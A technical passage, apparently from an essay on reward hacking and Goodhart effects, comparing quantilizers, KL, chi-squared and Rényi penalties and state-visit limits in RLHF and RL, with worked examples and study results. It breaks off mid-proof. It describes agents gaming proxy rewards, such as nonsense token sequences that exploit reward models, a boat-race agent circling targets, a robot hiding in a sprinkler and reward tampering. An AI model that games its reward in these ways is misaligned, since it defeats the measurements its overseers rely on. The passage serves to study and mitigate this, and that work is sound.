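To pass a threshold of 3, an action with a true value of 1 needs an error above 2, and one with a true value of −1 needs an error above 4, which is one-eighth as likely. At a threshold of 100, the required errors of 99 and 101 are almost equally likely, so a high score gives almost no information about the true value. If the error were normal, actions with a true value of 1 would become ever more likely relative to those with a value of −1 as the threshold rose, and the average true value of the actions that pass would approach 1.

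The quantilizer's guarantee still holds here, since it only limits expected harm and does not ensure a gain. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* recommends capping the maximum ratio, as quantilizers do, because this still gives positive utility under heavy-tailed errors. That is consistent with the table as long as the cap stays fixed, since the benefit disappears only as developers keep relaxing it.

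### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model with Starling. The scores of the Llama texts looked roughly normally distributed, as did the smaller model's scores of random tokens. Starling's scores of random tokens were ambiguous.

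Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so the experiment also included a search for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the Llama model was so unlikely to write it that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13.4 nats. The average reward would rise by only about 0.02, whereas the exploits in the theorem gain a lot of reward with little KL divergence. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and a light-tailed reward suggests but does not prove that the error is light-tailed.

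In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) still describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts, but not under attack. An existing attack feeds a policy's token IDs directly to a reward model and can find nonsensical sequences that receive very high scores. When they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy this way with a KL penalty, the upper tail of the rewards grew much heavier than a normal distribution's. The attacked model's reward kept rising, while the score from a second, independent reward model rose and then fell.

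With a Rényi penalty of order 2 or 4 in place of KL, the second score levelled off instead of falling, and the tails were lighter, especially at order 4. Making an ordinary reward heavy-tailed, by raising it to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping its sign, gave much the same result. This transformation leaves the ranking of responses unchanged, but quality under the KL penalty collapsed after an initial improvement. Under Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, quality mostly rose and then levelled off.

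The comparison does not separate the kind of penalty from its strength. It uses β = 1 throughout, and Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, so the same β restrains a policy at least as much at order 4 as at order 1. Part of the benefit could therefore come from stopping optimization earlier.

Their theory gives a separate reason to prefer the higher orders. If the reward's tail falls off at least as fast as exp(−x^θ) for some positive θ, as it does in many heavy-tailed distributions, then a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence of any order above 1 puts a finite bound on how far the average proxy reward can rise. The theorem does not show that the increase is real, and the bound stays well above zero even when the policy equals the reference. The theorem also does not cover tails such as 1/x³, for which Hölder's inequality requires an order above 1.5. The bound does apply to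 best-of-n sampling, whose Rényi divergence is at most log n at every order.

### Penalizing chi-squared divergence

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose penalizing chi-squared divergence when developers train a model on a fixed set of human comparisons. Their method modifies *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and fits the policy to the comparisons directly. DPO uses the fact that, at the KL-penalized optimum, the reward equals β·log w plus a constant. Huang and colleagues replace log w with w + log w. In code this changes one line, and it corresponds to the objective

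E[r] − β·(χ²/2 + KL).

The KL term keeps every probability above zero, which the derivation requires, and the chi-squared term protects against extreme optimization. If rewards span a range of B, the new optimum can raise a probability by a factor of at most about 1 + B/β, compared with exp(B/β) for a KL penalty alone. At β = 2 in the running example, these limits are 6 and 148. The new optimal policy takes D 4% of the time, compared with 50% under the KL penalty alone, and its true value is 0.39 instead of −4.45.

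Much of that improvement comes from the new penalty being stronger at the same β. A fairer test adjusts each method to reach a proxy reward of 2.8, the same as the 0.1-quantilizer. The chi-squared row uses the chi-squared penalty without the KL term.

| Method | Probability of D | True value |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 0.21 | −1.35 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 0.14 | −0.08 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 0.10 | 0.80 |

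The chi-squared penalty still does better than KL at equal proxy reward, though not as well as limiting every ratio.

#### The guarantee

Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error under the reference, and let C = 1 + χ² for whatever policy the training produces. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error under that policy is at most ε√C. For any positive β,

ε√C ≤ β·C + ε²/(4β),

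because the difference between the two sides is a perfect square. A penalty of β·C therefore covers the reward model's possible error for every policy at once, apart from a fixed remainder of ε²/(4β). A KL penalty can't do this, because C can be enormous while KL divergence is small.

Huang and colleagues use this to compare the trained policy with any other policy one might have wanted, whose own value of C we can call C\*. Leaving out constants, the trained policy falls short by at most

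ε√C\* + β·C\* + ε²/β.

The estimation error ε² shrinks in proportion to the number of comparisons. With enough comparisons and a suitable β, the trained policy does about as well as any policy that the reference covers well. In the running example, C\* is 5.3 for always taking C and 100 for always taking D. DPO has no such guarantee, because the amount of data it needs can depend on the worst-covered policy the model could represent, even when a well-covered policy would suffice.

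An example with four actions and n comparisons illustrates this. Action 0 has a reference probability of 1/2 and a reward of 1/2. Actions 1 and 2 each have a probability of 1/(2n), and one of them has a reward of 1 and the other 0. Action 3 has the remaining probability and a reward of 0. The comparisons have a fair chance of including neither action 1 nor action 2, in which case the data don't show which is better and training may favor the wrong one. If it does, with n = 100 and β = 0.1, the KL-penalized policy takes that wrong action 60% of the time, while the policy with the new penalty takes it about 3% of the time. A larger β makes the KL version safer but leaves more probability on action 3. Even at the best β for the KL version, its average reward is about 0.08 lower than from always taking action 0, compared with about 0.02 lower for the new penalty.

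#### The price

The guarantee assumes that more comparisons make the reward model more accurate. This requires that the model can represent the true reward and that people's choices reflect it. If nobody who compares responses can see the flaw in D, collecting more comparisons won't reduce the error. In the running example, ε² stays at 0.01×20² = 4.

The term β·C\* is the loss from caution when the proxy is right. If D were a real breakthrough worth the full 10, the KL-penalized policy at β = 2 would be worth 5.47 and the new one only 1.22. The best β depends on C\* for a policy that the developers don't yet know, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose β from data. Choosing β without knowing C\* replaces √C\* in the guarantee with C\*. The constants also grow exponentially with the range of the reward, as they do in earlier analyses that use the Bradley–Terry model. If people's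 preferences do not follow from a single score, for example because they are circular, no method can offer a guarantee of this kind.

In a test on summarizing Reddit posts, GPT-4o judged how often each trained model's summary beat a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | New penalty | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
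| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting in the first row, the difference is within the noise. The new method's advantage is that it tolerates bad settings, which matters when developers have no measure of true quality to use for tuning. The model had only a billion parameters, and Huang and colleagues call the experiment preliminary.

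### Bounding the reward instead

Developers can avoid the worst case by bounding the reward, without changing the penalty. With rewards between 0 and 1, a policy with a KL divergence of 0.003 nats can gain at most √(0.003/2) ≈ 0.04 of proxy reward, which rules out the unlimited gains of the heavy-tailed case. Kwa and colleagues agree that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. The bound has to apply to each response separately. If developers apply a bounded function to the average reward, a few extreme responses can bring the function's value near its ceiling, and the best policies again have almost no KL divergence and no real improvement.

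A bounded reward can still be large compared with β. In the earlier example, a one-in-a-million trick became the policy's usual behaviour at β = 0.05. Bounding the proxy reward also doesn't limit the hidden harm.

A cap on the proxy protects against extreme optimization only if it is low enough. If the designers in the running example cap the proxy at 2, C and D earn the same reward, and the tilted policy keeps them in the reference's ratio of 19 to 1. Even as β approaches zero, the policy takes D only 5% of the time and has a true value of 1.4. With a cap of 5, D still scores highest, so the probability of taking it approaches 1 as β approaches zero. The lower cap works because C, which is harmless and fairly common under the reference, can reach it. But that cap would also keep the agent from favoring D over C if D were a real breakthrough.

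Kwa and colleagues give financial trading as a case where this loss is serious. Returns are heavy-tailed, so clipping a trading agent's rewards would remove its incentive to increase its largest gains or reduce its largest losses. They think clipping does little harm when the reward is only a stand-in, as in Atari research, where score changes are routinely clipped to between −1 and 1.

Maier and colleagues point out that nobody can confirm in advance that the errors are mild. Tail measurements like those from 2024 don't confirm this either, because they describe the outputs of a particular search, and further training is a stronger search.

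Some researchers therefore try to make the reward more reliable for the responses that optimization produces. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes the reward model to give unfamiliar responses low scores. Policies trained with a KL penalty did much better than those trained without one under the original reward model, but worse under the pessimistic one. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steers training toward flat regions, where small changes to the policy barely change its score, after finding that reward models tend to be more accurate there. This method outperformed a KL penalty in several experiments, including one where it stopped a model from exploiting an AI judge of mathematics answers.

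## Do the guarantees survive many decisions in a row?

The limits described so far apply to a single decision, but an agent that maintains software or controls a machine makes thousands. Suppose an agent faces the choice in the running example ten times and acts as a 0.1-quantilizer each time. A sequence's probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the increases at each step multiply. Choosing D ten times in a row has a probability of 0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰ under the reference and 0.1¹⁰ = 10⁻¹⁰ under the quantilizer. The quantilizer therefore makes this sequence ten billion times as likely as it is under the reference, although it makes no single action more than ten times as likely.

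KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio, and the logarithm of a product is a sum, so KL divergences add across decisions. Chi-squared divergence behaves more like the maximum ratio, because 1 + χ² multiplies across independent decisions.

| Measure for the 0.1-quantilizer | One decision | Ten decisions |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 1.63 | 16.3 |
| 1 + χ² | 5.3 | 16 million |
| Maximum ratio | 10 | 10 billion |
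| Expected hidden cost, if costs add | 2 | 20 |

### When hidden costs add

The last row grows slowly because expectations add. If the total cost of a sequence is the sum of a cost for each action, and each action's cost averages k under the reference, then

E[total cost] = E[c(a₁)] + … + E[c(a₁₀)] ≤ 10·k/q.

The reference's total is 10k, so the quantilizer's expected total is at most 1/q = 10 times that, however long the run. But the reference's total also grows with each decision, so the limit gives little protection over a long run. If taking D once is enough to ruin everything, the reference has a 39% chance of ruin over fifty decisions, and the quantilizer has a 99.5% chance.

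The argument fails when the harm depends on a combination of actions. Suppose the agent that maintains the electricity grid can loosen a safety threshold slightly with each update, and a blackout happens only after ten such changes in a row. If the reference loosens the threshold in 5% of updates and the quantilizer in 50%, the chance of ten in a row rises from about one in ten trillion to about one in a thousand.

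Taylor gives a more extreme example. A trading program buys or sells one share every minute, and its reference is a fair coin. Unknown to its designers, another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, then runs the file as a program after a million trades. A policy could choose its trades to spell out the code of a dangerous AI. No single trade would be more than twice as likely as under the reference, so anyone who assumed that the harms of separate trades add up would conclude that the policy was at most twice as harmful as the reference. Taylor points out that a quantilizer that drew each trade separately would not write this program, but the example shows how misleading it can be to assume that harms add up.

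### Quantilizing the whole run

An agent can avoid the assumption by treating a whole sequence of decisions as one action and sampling from the top fraction q of sequences. The one-decision theorem then applies to any non-negative cost, including costs that depend on combinations of decisions.

In another of Taylor's examples, an agent plays two games, naming a number between 0 and 1 in each and earning that amount. The reference picks both numbers uniformly. An agent that quantilizes each game separately at q = 1/8 always names two numbers above 0.875. The reference does this with probability 1/64, so a harm that occurs only in that region becomes 64 times as likely. An agent that quantilizes the pair at q = 1/8 samples from all pairs that sum to at least 1.5, and no harm becomes more than eight times as likely. This agent earns 1.67 on average, while the one that quantilizes separately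 earns 1.88. To keep the eightfold limit while quantilizing separately, an agent would need q ≈ 0.35 in each game and would earn 1.65 on average.

This protection becomes more restrictive over a long run. Ten separate decisions stay within a combined ratio of ten only if each has a maximum ratio of about 1.26, which means q ≈ 0.79 and behaviour close to imitating the reference. Sampling whole runs makes better use of the same limit, but it can also select for exploits. In the running example, about 9.6% of the reference's ten-step runs contain at least one D, and most of those runs are among the highest-scoring.

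| Method over ten decisions | Proxy reward | Hidden cost | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 7.8 | 2.0 | 5.8 |
| Separate decisions, q = 0.1 | 28.0 | 20.0 | 8.0 |
| Separate decisions, q = 0.79 | 9.8 | 2.5 | 7.3 |
| Whole run, q = 0.1 | 16.6 | 18.8 | −2.2 |

The agent that samples whole runs takes D at least once in 90% of them. Its expected cost stays below the limit of 20, but it earns too little proxy reward to make up for it. Its stronger guarantee would matter if the harm came from a rare combination of actions, but here each D does separate harm. This trade-off may partly explain the poor behaviour in repeated games that MIRI mentions.

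### Small changes in action, large changes in state

In the examples above, the agent faces the same choice each time, regardless of what came before. In most tasks, an action also changes the situation the agent faces next.

Suppose an agent first opens either a test copy of a system or the live system, then makes a routine edit. The reference policy opens the live system 1% of the time, and an edit there has a hidden cost of 20. A new policy opens the live system 10% of the time and then edits exactly as the reference would. The KL divergence from the reference is 0.14 nats for the first decision and zero for the second, but the expected hidden cost rises from 0.2 to 2.

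If 99 edits follow the first decision instead of one, the expected cost rises from about 20 to about 200. The KL divergence is still 0.14 nats in total, or 0.0014 per decision. A developer who monitors the per-decision average would see a policy almost identical to the reference, even though it spends ten times as much time in the live system.

A limit on visited states directly restricts how far a policy's states can drift from the reference's. Let d(s) be the share of its time that a policy spends in state s, usually with later steps counting for less, and let d0(s) be the same share for the reference. The limit applies to the ratio d(s)/d0(s), or to a divergence between the two distributions. It leaves the agent free to take unfamiliar actions that lead to familiar states, which a limit on actions would discourage.

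The KL divergence between the two distributions of visits is at most the sum of the action KL divergences, with later steps discounted in the same way. A penalty on the sum therefore limits both the sum and the divergence between visits, but a penalty on the average can become negligible over a long task.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no increasing function of the average divergence can prevent this kind of failure in every problem, whether the divergence is KL, chi-squared or another of the same general type. In their construction, the reference policy leaves a good state for a bad one with a small probability at each step, and the new policy doubles that probability. As the task gets longer and the probability correspondingly smaller, the average penalty on actions approaches zero, but the share of time spent in the bad state still rises by about a third.

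### A quantilizer for visited states

Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, completed an extension of the quantilizer to finite decision processes, in which an agent moves among a fixed set of states with known transition probabilities. The extension again describes a game against an opponent who has seen the policy. The opponent attaches a hidden penalty P(s) ≥ 0 to each state, subject to the condition that the penalty averages at most 1 over the states the reference visits. The agent looks for the policy with the highest worst-case value of

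Σ d(s)·R(s) − η·Σ d(s)·P(s),

where R is the proxy reward and η is the average hidden cost that the designers are prepared to assume under the reference.

As in a single decision, the opponent does the most damage by putting the whole penalty where the ratio to the reference is highest, so the agent's problem is to maximize

E[R] − η·max d(s)/d0(s).

In the running example, with each action treated as a state, η = 0.2 gives a quantilizer with q = 0.2 and a guaranteed value of 2.4 − 0.2×5 = 1.4.

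With several steps, the agent can no longer just sample from the top fraction of states, because it may have to pass through some states to reach others. But with geometric discounting, in which each step counts for a fixed fraction of the one before, at least one best policy is *stationary*, meaning that its action probabilities depend only on the current state. This is because both terms of the objective depend only on how often the agent visits each state, and a stationary policy can produce the same visits as any policy that uses memory. To build it, we record how often the original policy takes each action in each state and use the same frequencies. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, the best stationary policy may have to randomize.

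The same fact makes the computation manageable. Let x(s, a) be the discounted share of time in which the agent is in state s and takes action a. The proxy reward is linear in these numbers, and so are the equations that require arrivals in each state to match its visits. If M is the maximum ratio, the remaining constraint is

Σ x(s, a) ≤ M·d0(s) for every state s, summing over the actions a,

which is also linear. Maximizing the proxy reward minus η·M is thus a linear program, which a computer can solve in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Kosoy had first shown how to approximate the best policy to any accuracy and then showed that an exact solution is also possible in polynomial time.

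The guarantee doesn't weaken as the task gets longer. A policy that copies the reference has a maximum ratio of 1, so the best policy guarantees at least the reference's average reward minus η at any discount rate.

However, the definition of a state still assumes additive costs. The penalty for visiting a state can't depend on how the agent got there, so the state must record everything that affects the harm. For the trading program, the designers would have to know that the file matters and include its contents in each state. After n trades, there are 2ⁿ possible files. The algorithm's running time is polynomial in the number of states, but this is little help because that number doubles every minute.

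### Sampling places instead of policies

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* gives a guarantee that depends on how many states have a wrong reward, rather than on an average cost. The agent explores until it has visited every state, then picks one at random from those whose apparent reward is at least δ, and stays there.

Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and at most m of the n states are *corrupt*, meaning that their apparent reward is wrong. Suppose also that good states are common, in the sense that at most a fraction δ of states have a true reward below δ, for every δ. The agent then has at least (1 − δ)·n candidates if corruption only inflates rewards. At most m of them are corrupt, and those may be worth nothing, so the expected true reward per step is at least

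δ·(1 − m/((1 − δ)·n)).

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(m/n), which guarantees a long-run average reward of at least (1 − √(m/n))² per step. If one state in a thousand is corrupt, that is about 0.94. A guarantee like this requires some limit on the errors, because if any pattern of corruption is possible, every policy's worst-case shortfall is at least half that of the worst policy.

The agent has to sample states rather than actions because many actions can lead to the same state. In one example, a single action leads to an honest state with a reward just under 1, and all the other actions lead to a corrupt state that appears to be worth 1 but is worth nothing. If there are many such actions, a softmax policy nearly always ends up in the corrupt state. An agent that samples between the two states ends up in the honest one half the time.

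Sampling among high-scoring policies fails for a similar reason. If there are many ways to reach and leave one corrupt state, many policies can earn most of their reward there, and choosing randomly among them offers no protection. A more general version of the agent therefore groups states into sets that don't overlap, each with a policy that earns a substantial part of its reward from every state in the set. The agent draws a state at random and follows the policy for that state's set.

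This version works even if the agent cannot stay in one place, but the guarantee is weak when the agent spends most of its time travelling between rewarding states. It also requires estimating the value of every stationary policy, and the paper presents it only as a theoretical device.

How much reward the agent must give up depends on the task. In a boat-racing game, an agent learned to circle in a lagoon hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race. Circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so the paper suggests that a quantilizing agent could give up about 20% of the score and sample from a wide range of winning policies. Tampering with the reward signal might earn far more than doing the task as intended, so avoiding it could require giving up more. But the paper speculates that tampering may take a rare and deliberate series of actions, so a random draw would be less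 likely to include it.

### Limiting visits in practice

Laidlaw and colleagues developed a limit on visits for larger problems. Their definition of reward hacking also depends on visits, because it uses the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. The proxy can therefore be very wrong where that policy rarely goes.

Let ρ be that correlation, and measure both rewards in standard deviations under the reference. For any policy that goes only where the reference sometimes goes,

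gain in true reward ≥ (1/ρ)·[gain in proxy reward − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²)],

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two distributions of visits. The proof considers the standardized proxy minus ρ times the standardized true reward. Under the reference, this difference has a mean of zero and a variance of 1 − ρ². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits how far its mean can rise under another policy, just as it does for a single decision.

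For example, suppose the proxy reward rises by 0.5 standard deviations at χ² = 0.25. The true reward must then rise by at least 0.25 standard deviations if ρ = 0.8, and by at least 0.08 if ρ = 0.3.

Copying the reference makes the right-hand side zero, so a policy that maximizes the right-hand side can't do worse than the reference, though it may not do better. For every correlation below 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a problem in which some policy improves both rewards but no policy makes the right-hand side positive. The theorem doesn't cover the running example, because the correlation there is negative. The right strength for the penalty also depends on ρ, which designers can't calculate without measurements of the true reward.

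Visits are harder to limit than actions because no simple formula gives their probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the reference's, and use its output to estimate the ratio between the two policies' visit probabilities. They alternate between updating this classifier and training the policy with PPO. The estimate may be least reliable for states that the reference rarely visits, because the classifier has few reference examples of them.

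They tested the method on five tasks:

- In a traffic simulator, the agent controls a few cars among human drivers. The proxy is average speed, and the true reward is lower total commuting time. Without a penalty, the cars block the on-ramps so that traffic on the highway can move freely.
- In a pandemic simulator, the agent sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political cost.
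- In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, the agent gives insulin. The true reward measures the patient's health, while the proxy puts more weight on the cost of insulin.
- In a small grid, a robot waters tomatoes. The proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered.
- In an RLHF task, a small reward model is the proxy and a larger one stands in for the true reward.

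The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with each method at its best penalty strength. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Task | Reference | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on visits | Chi-squared on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
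| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | Not tested separately | Not tested separately | Not tested |

The insulin task shows most clearly why visits matter. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference at each step stays close to it in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Limiting actions brought no improvement over the reference, while limiting visits closed about 86% of the gap between the reference and a policy trained on the true reward. Nearly all of that gain came from the switch to visits. Changing from KL to chi-squared divergence added little, though it mattered more on the tomato task.

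On the pandemic task, the chi-squared limit on visits closed only about 11% of the gap. A variant that counted visits to states and ignored actions did better there, scoring −10.68, but it scored −2.18 on the traffic task, barely above the reference. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best penalty strength using the true reward, which developers normally can't do. But they found that chi-squared penalties and limits on visits tended to work over a wider range of strengths, which should make a poor choice less harmful.

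### Conversations and tools

For a language model that writes one response to a prompt, limits on actions and limits on visits are the same. If we treat the whole response as one action, the prompt is the only state, and the policy can't affect it. If we treat each token as an action, the state is the text so far, which only one sequence of tokens can produce. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the summed KL divergence of the token choices equals the KL divergence of the visits in this case. The chi-squared penalty on actions in the RLHF task was therefore also a penalty on visits. It scored 16.94 and the KL penalty scored 16.81, but the KL runs varied by more than this difference.

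Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two kinds of limit to diverge as developers train models for long conversations and tool use. An agent that edits files can produce the same final files through many sequences of commands, so a summed KL penalty on its commands may discourage a new but harmless sequence that leads to a familiar result. If developers instead average the penalty over thousands of commands, a single command that gives the agent access to a live system barely changes the average.

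## Where does the reference distribution come from, and what if it is a bad one?

Quantilizers and KL penalties measure departures from a reference distribution, but neither method specifies how to choose that distribution. A poor choice can undo the protection. If the reference in the running example took D 10% of the time instead of 1%, and A 9 percentage points less often, the 0.1-quantilizer would take D every time, just like a maximizer. The tilted policy at β = 5 would take D 41% of the time instead of 6%.

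Maximum entropy inference and the entropy bonus also have this problem. They don't mention a reference, but they use a uniform distribution over a list of possibilities that somebody has to write.

### Dividing up the possibilities

We gave the die that averages 4.5 six possible results by counting its faces. On a standard die, the patterns for two, three and six look different after a quarter turn, so a forecaster who also records the pattern's orientation has nine possible results. Maximizing entropy over all nine, with the same mean, raises the probability of a six from 0.35 to 0.43, although the forecaster has learned nothing new about which face is likely to land up.

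Halpern and Koller's *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference* gives an example with no constraints. If the only variable is whether an object is colourful, maximum entropy gives a probability of 1/2 that it is. If "colourful" means red, blue or green, and each may be true or false separately, seven of the eight combinations count as colourful and the probability becomes 7/8.

They also show that any useful rule must depend on such choices to some extent. In a simplified version of their argument, a rule with no information gives every possibility the same probability α, however we describe the alternatives. If an object can't be both red and blue, then "red", "blue" and "red or blue" must all get α. But the probability of "red or blue" is 2α, so α is zero. The same reasoning gives "not red" a probability of zero, even though the probabilities of "red" and "not red" must add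 up to 1. A rule that gives the same answer under every description therefore lets us conclude little more than what follows logically from the facts.

Halpern and Koller take this as support for the view that a choice of language carries information. They are uneasy about it, because two agents with different sensors should not disagree about the distance to a tree before either has observed anything.

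The worst-case argument for maximum entropy gives some guidance on how to divide the results. In the game that Grünwald and Dawid analyze, the forecaster should divide them the same way the loss does. If only the face matters, the worst expected log loss is 1.61 for the six-way forecast and 2.04 for the nine-way forecast. If the forecaster must also predict the orientation, the nine-way forecast is the safest.

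The usual fix is to use the version of the rule that includes a starting distribution, here called the *base measure* m. For the die, m can give each face a probability of 1/6, split equally among that face's orientations. This brings the probability of a six back to 0.35.

Continuous quantities require a reference distribution, m. Suppose a 60-kilometre trip took between one and two hours. Spreading probability evenly over the time gives a 1/2 chance that it took less than an hour and a half. Spreading it evenly over the average speed, which was between 30 and 60 kilometres per hour, gives 2/3. Using −∫ p log(p/m) as the entropy avoids this conflict, because a change of variables multiplies p and m by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio.

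But the forecaster still has to supply m. *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (2008) acknowledges that this choice relies on prior knowledge. As *Topics in Applied Mathematics and Nonlinear Waves* (2019) explains, the maximum entropy distribution with no constraints is m itself, so the principle can modify a prior but can't provide one. Halpern and Koller reach the same conclusion for finite lists of possibilities, where maximum entropy has exactly the weaknesses of the uniform prior. The maximum entropy answer stays the same if every possibility is split into the same number of parts, but can change if some are split more finely than others.

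### Copies of an action

An entropy bonus has the same weakness. At β = 5 in the running example, the softmax policy takes D with probability 0.67. Now suppose D comes in ten versions that differ only in a file name. Each has the original's weight, exp(10/5) = 7.39, so their total probability is 73.9/77.6 = 0.95. In general, having n copies of an action has the same effect as adding β log n to its reward. Ten copies add 11.5 here, more than D's proxy reward of 10.

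Copies of an action can also make the agent look safer. The table compares the entropy bonus with a KL penalty at the same β. The KL penalty's reference distribution splits each action's original probability among its copies.

| How the designers list the actions | D with an entropy bonus | True value | D with a KL penalty | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four actions | 0.67 | −6.28 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
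| D in ten versions | 0.95 | −9.47 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| C in a hundred versions | 0.05 | 1.42 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Every action in ten versions | 0.67 | −6.28 | 0.06 | 0.16 |

The ten versions of D together still have a reference probability of 1%, so the KL penalty is unaffected, and a quantilizer would be unaffected too. The problem returns if designers instead list ten versions and give each one D's original 1%.

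Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a remedy that doesn't require a reference. When each action has a fixed result, they replace the usual bonus for an action, −log π(a), with

−log(π(a) + the probability of all other actions that lead to the same next state).

The agent then maximizes entropy, counting equivalent actions as one. To find out which actions are equivalent, it learns to guess the action from the states before and after it, so it doesn't need a full model of the environment. In the running example, this would return D from 0.95 to 0.67 if the ten versions led to the same state, but they don't if the state includes file names. The result therefore depends on how states are divided instead of how actions are divided, and the method still gives harmful results as much initial weight as harmless ones.

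### How many bits of choice?

To avoid judging what is normal, designers might use a reference distribution that covers every strategy the agent could carry out. One objection to quantilizers is that, with such a reference, a quantilizer is just a maximizer that can use only a limited number of bits to select its strategy.

Suppose the reference favours simple strategies, so that one that takes n bits to describe has a probability of at least about 2⁻ⁿ. The best strategy that n bits can describe, together with anything better, then makes up at least that share of the reference, so a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ always does at least as well as that strategy. Conversely, a numbered list of a few times 1/q random draws from the reference will almost certainly include one in the top fraction q, and giving its number takes about log₂(1/q) bits. A maximizer allowed that many bits can therefore match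 the quantilizer. Both results hold up to a constant number of bits, which depends on the description language.

If the reference distribution is random motor commands, a useful quantilizer needs a tiny q, because nearly all such commands just make a robot twitch. If a plan for making coffee takes 1,000 bits to describe, q must be around 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which makes the limit of k/q on the hidden harm too large to be useful. With 1,000 bits of optimization, a maximizer could find a plan much worse than making coffee.

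Defenders of quantilizers reply that safety was always supposed to come from using trusted behaviour as the reference. If people steering the robot with a joystick make coffee about half the time, a quantilizer that samples from the best quarter of their attempts would outperform them while applying only 2 bits of selection to things people actually do.

In the running example, a 0.1-quantilizer has 3.3 bits of choice. If its reference is uniform over the four actions, D alone fills the top tenth, so the agent always takes it. Under the original reference, the agent takes D only 10% of the time.

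The objection is therefore correct about references that cover all strategies, but it doesn't apply to quantilizers that imitate people, as long as they need only a few bits. Each extra bit doubles the limit on expected harm. A task that people almost never manage could require 20 bits, which would multiply the limit by about a million.

### A model of trusted behaviour

Nobody knows a person's exact action probabilities, so designers have to estimate them from demonstrations. A very accurate model might predict a single action with near certainty, which would leave a quantilizer almost nothing to choose from. A less accurate model spreads its predictions more widely, but some of that spread comes from the model's lack of information rather than from variety in what people do.

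Designers could create variety by asking what the person would have done if the room had been slightly colder, or if the options had been in a different order. This should be harmless in most cases, but temperature should affect a decision about whether to wear a jacket.

Cohen and colleagues study what happens when an agent stays close to a model whose spread comes from uncertainty about what a trusted person would do. In the running example, suppose the person never takes D, and the reference's 1% is the model's error. The KL divergence of the person from the model is log(1/0.99) = 0.01 nats. The tilted policy at β = 10 is also 0.01 nats from the model, but it takes D 2.5% of the time. Its KL divergence from the person is infinite because the person never takes D.

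Two distributions can each be close to a model in KL divergence without being close to each other. Training a model on demonstrations minimizes the divergence of the person from the model. Divergence in this direction heavily penalizes the model for missing something the person does, but barely penalizes it for giving 1% probability to something the person never does. An agent that seeks high reward can then look for those options.

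An imitator that acts on its own predictions doesn't look for them, and would take D only 1% of the time. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. Their argument is compatible with the warning about KL penalties, which concerns an optimizer that uses the imitator as its reference.

The gap also weakens the quantilizer's guarantee. In its limit of k/q, k is the average hidden cost under the distribution the quantilizer samples from, which here is the model. The model's average is 0.2 and the person's is zero, so designers who measured k from the demonstrations would wrongly conclude that the agent could do no harm.

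### What the theorem assumes

Cohen and colleagues prove that this gap can be large even for an ideal learner. Their imitator uses *Solomonoff induction*, which includes every computable way of predicting what comes next. A predictor whose program is ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ), and the imitator updates these weights by Bayes's rule as it observes the actions of trusted people.

Suppose an event E has never happened. For every program that predicts a person's behaviour, there is another that makes the same predictions until E occurs and then predicts that the person will act like a reward maximizer. The second program needs some number Δ of extra bits to recognize E, define the reward and search for a good policy, so it starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. Since E has never happened, past data cannot distinguish the two programs.

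When E does occur, at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight is on programs that predict reward maximization from then on. If π is that maximizing policy and π0 is the imitator, then for every sequence of actions

π0(sequence) ≥ 2^(−Δ)·π(sequence).

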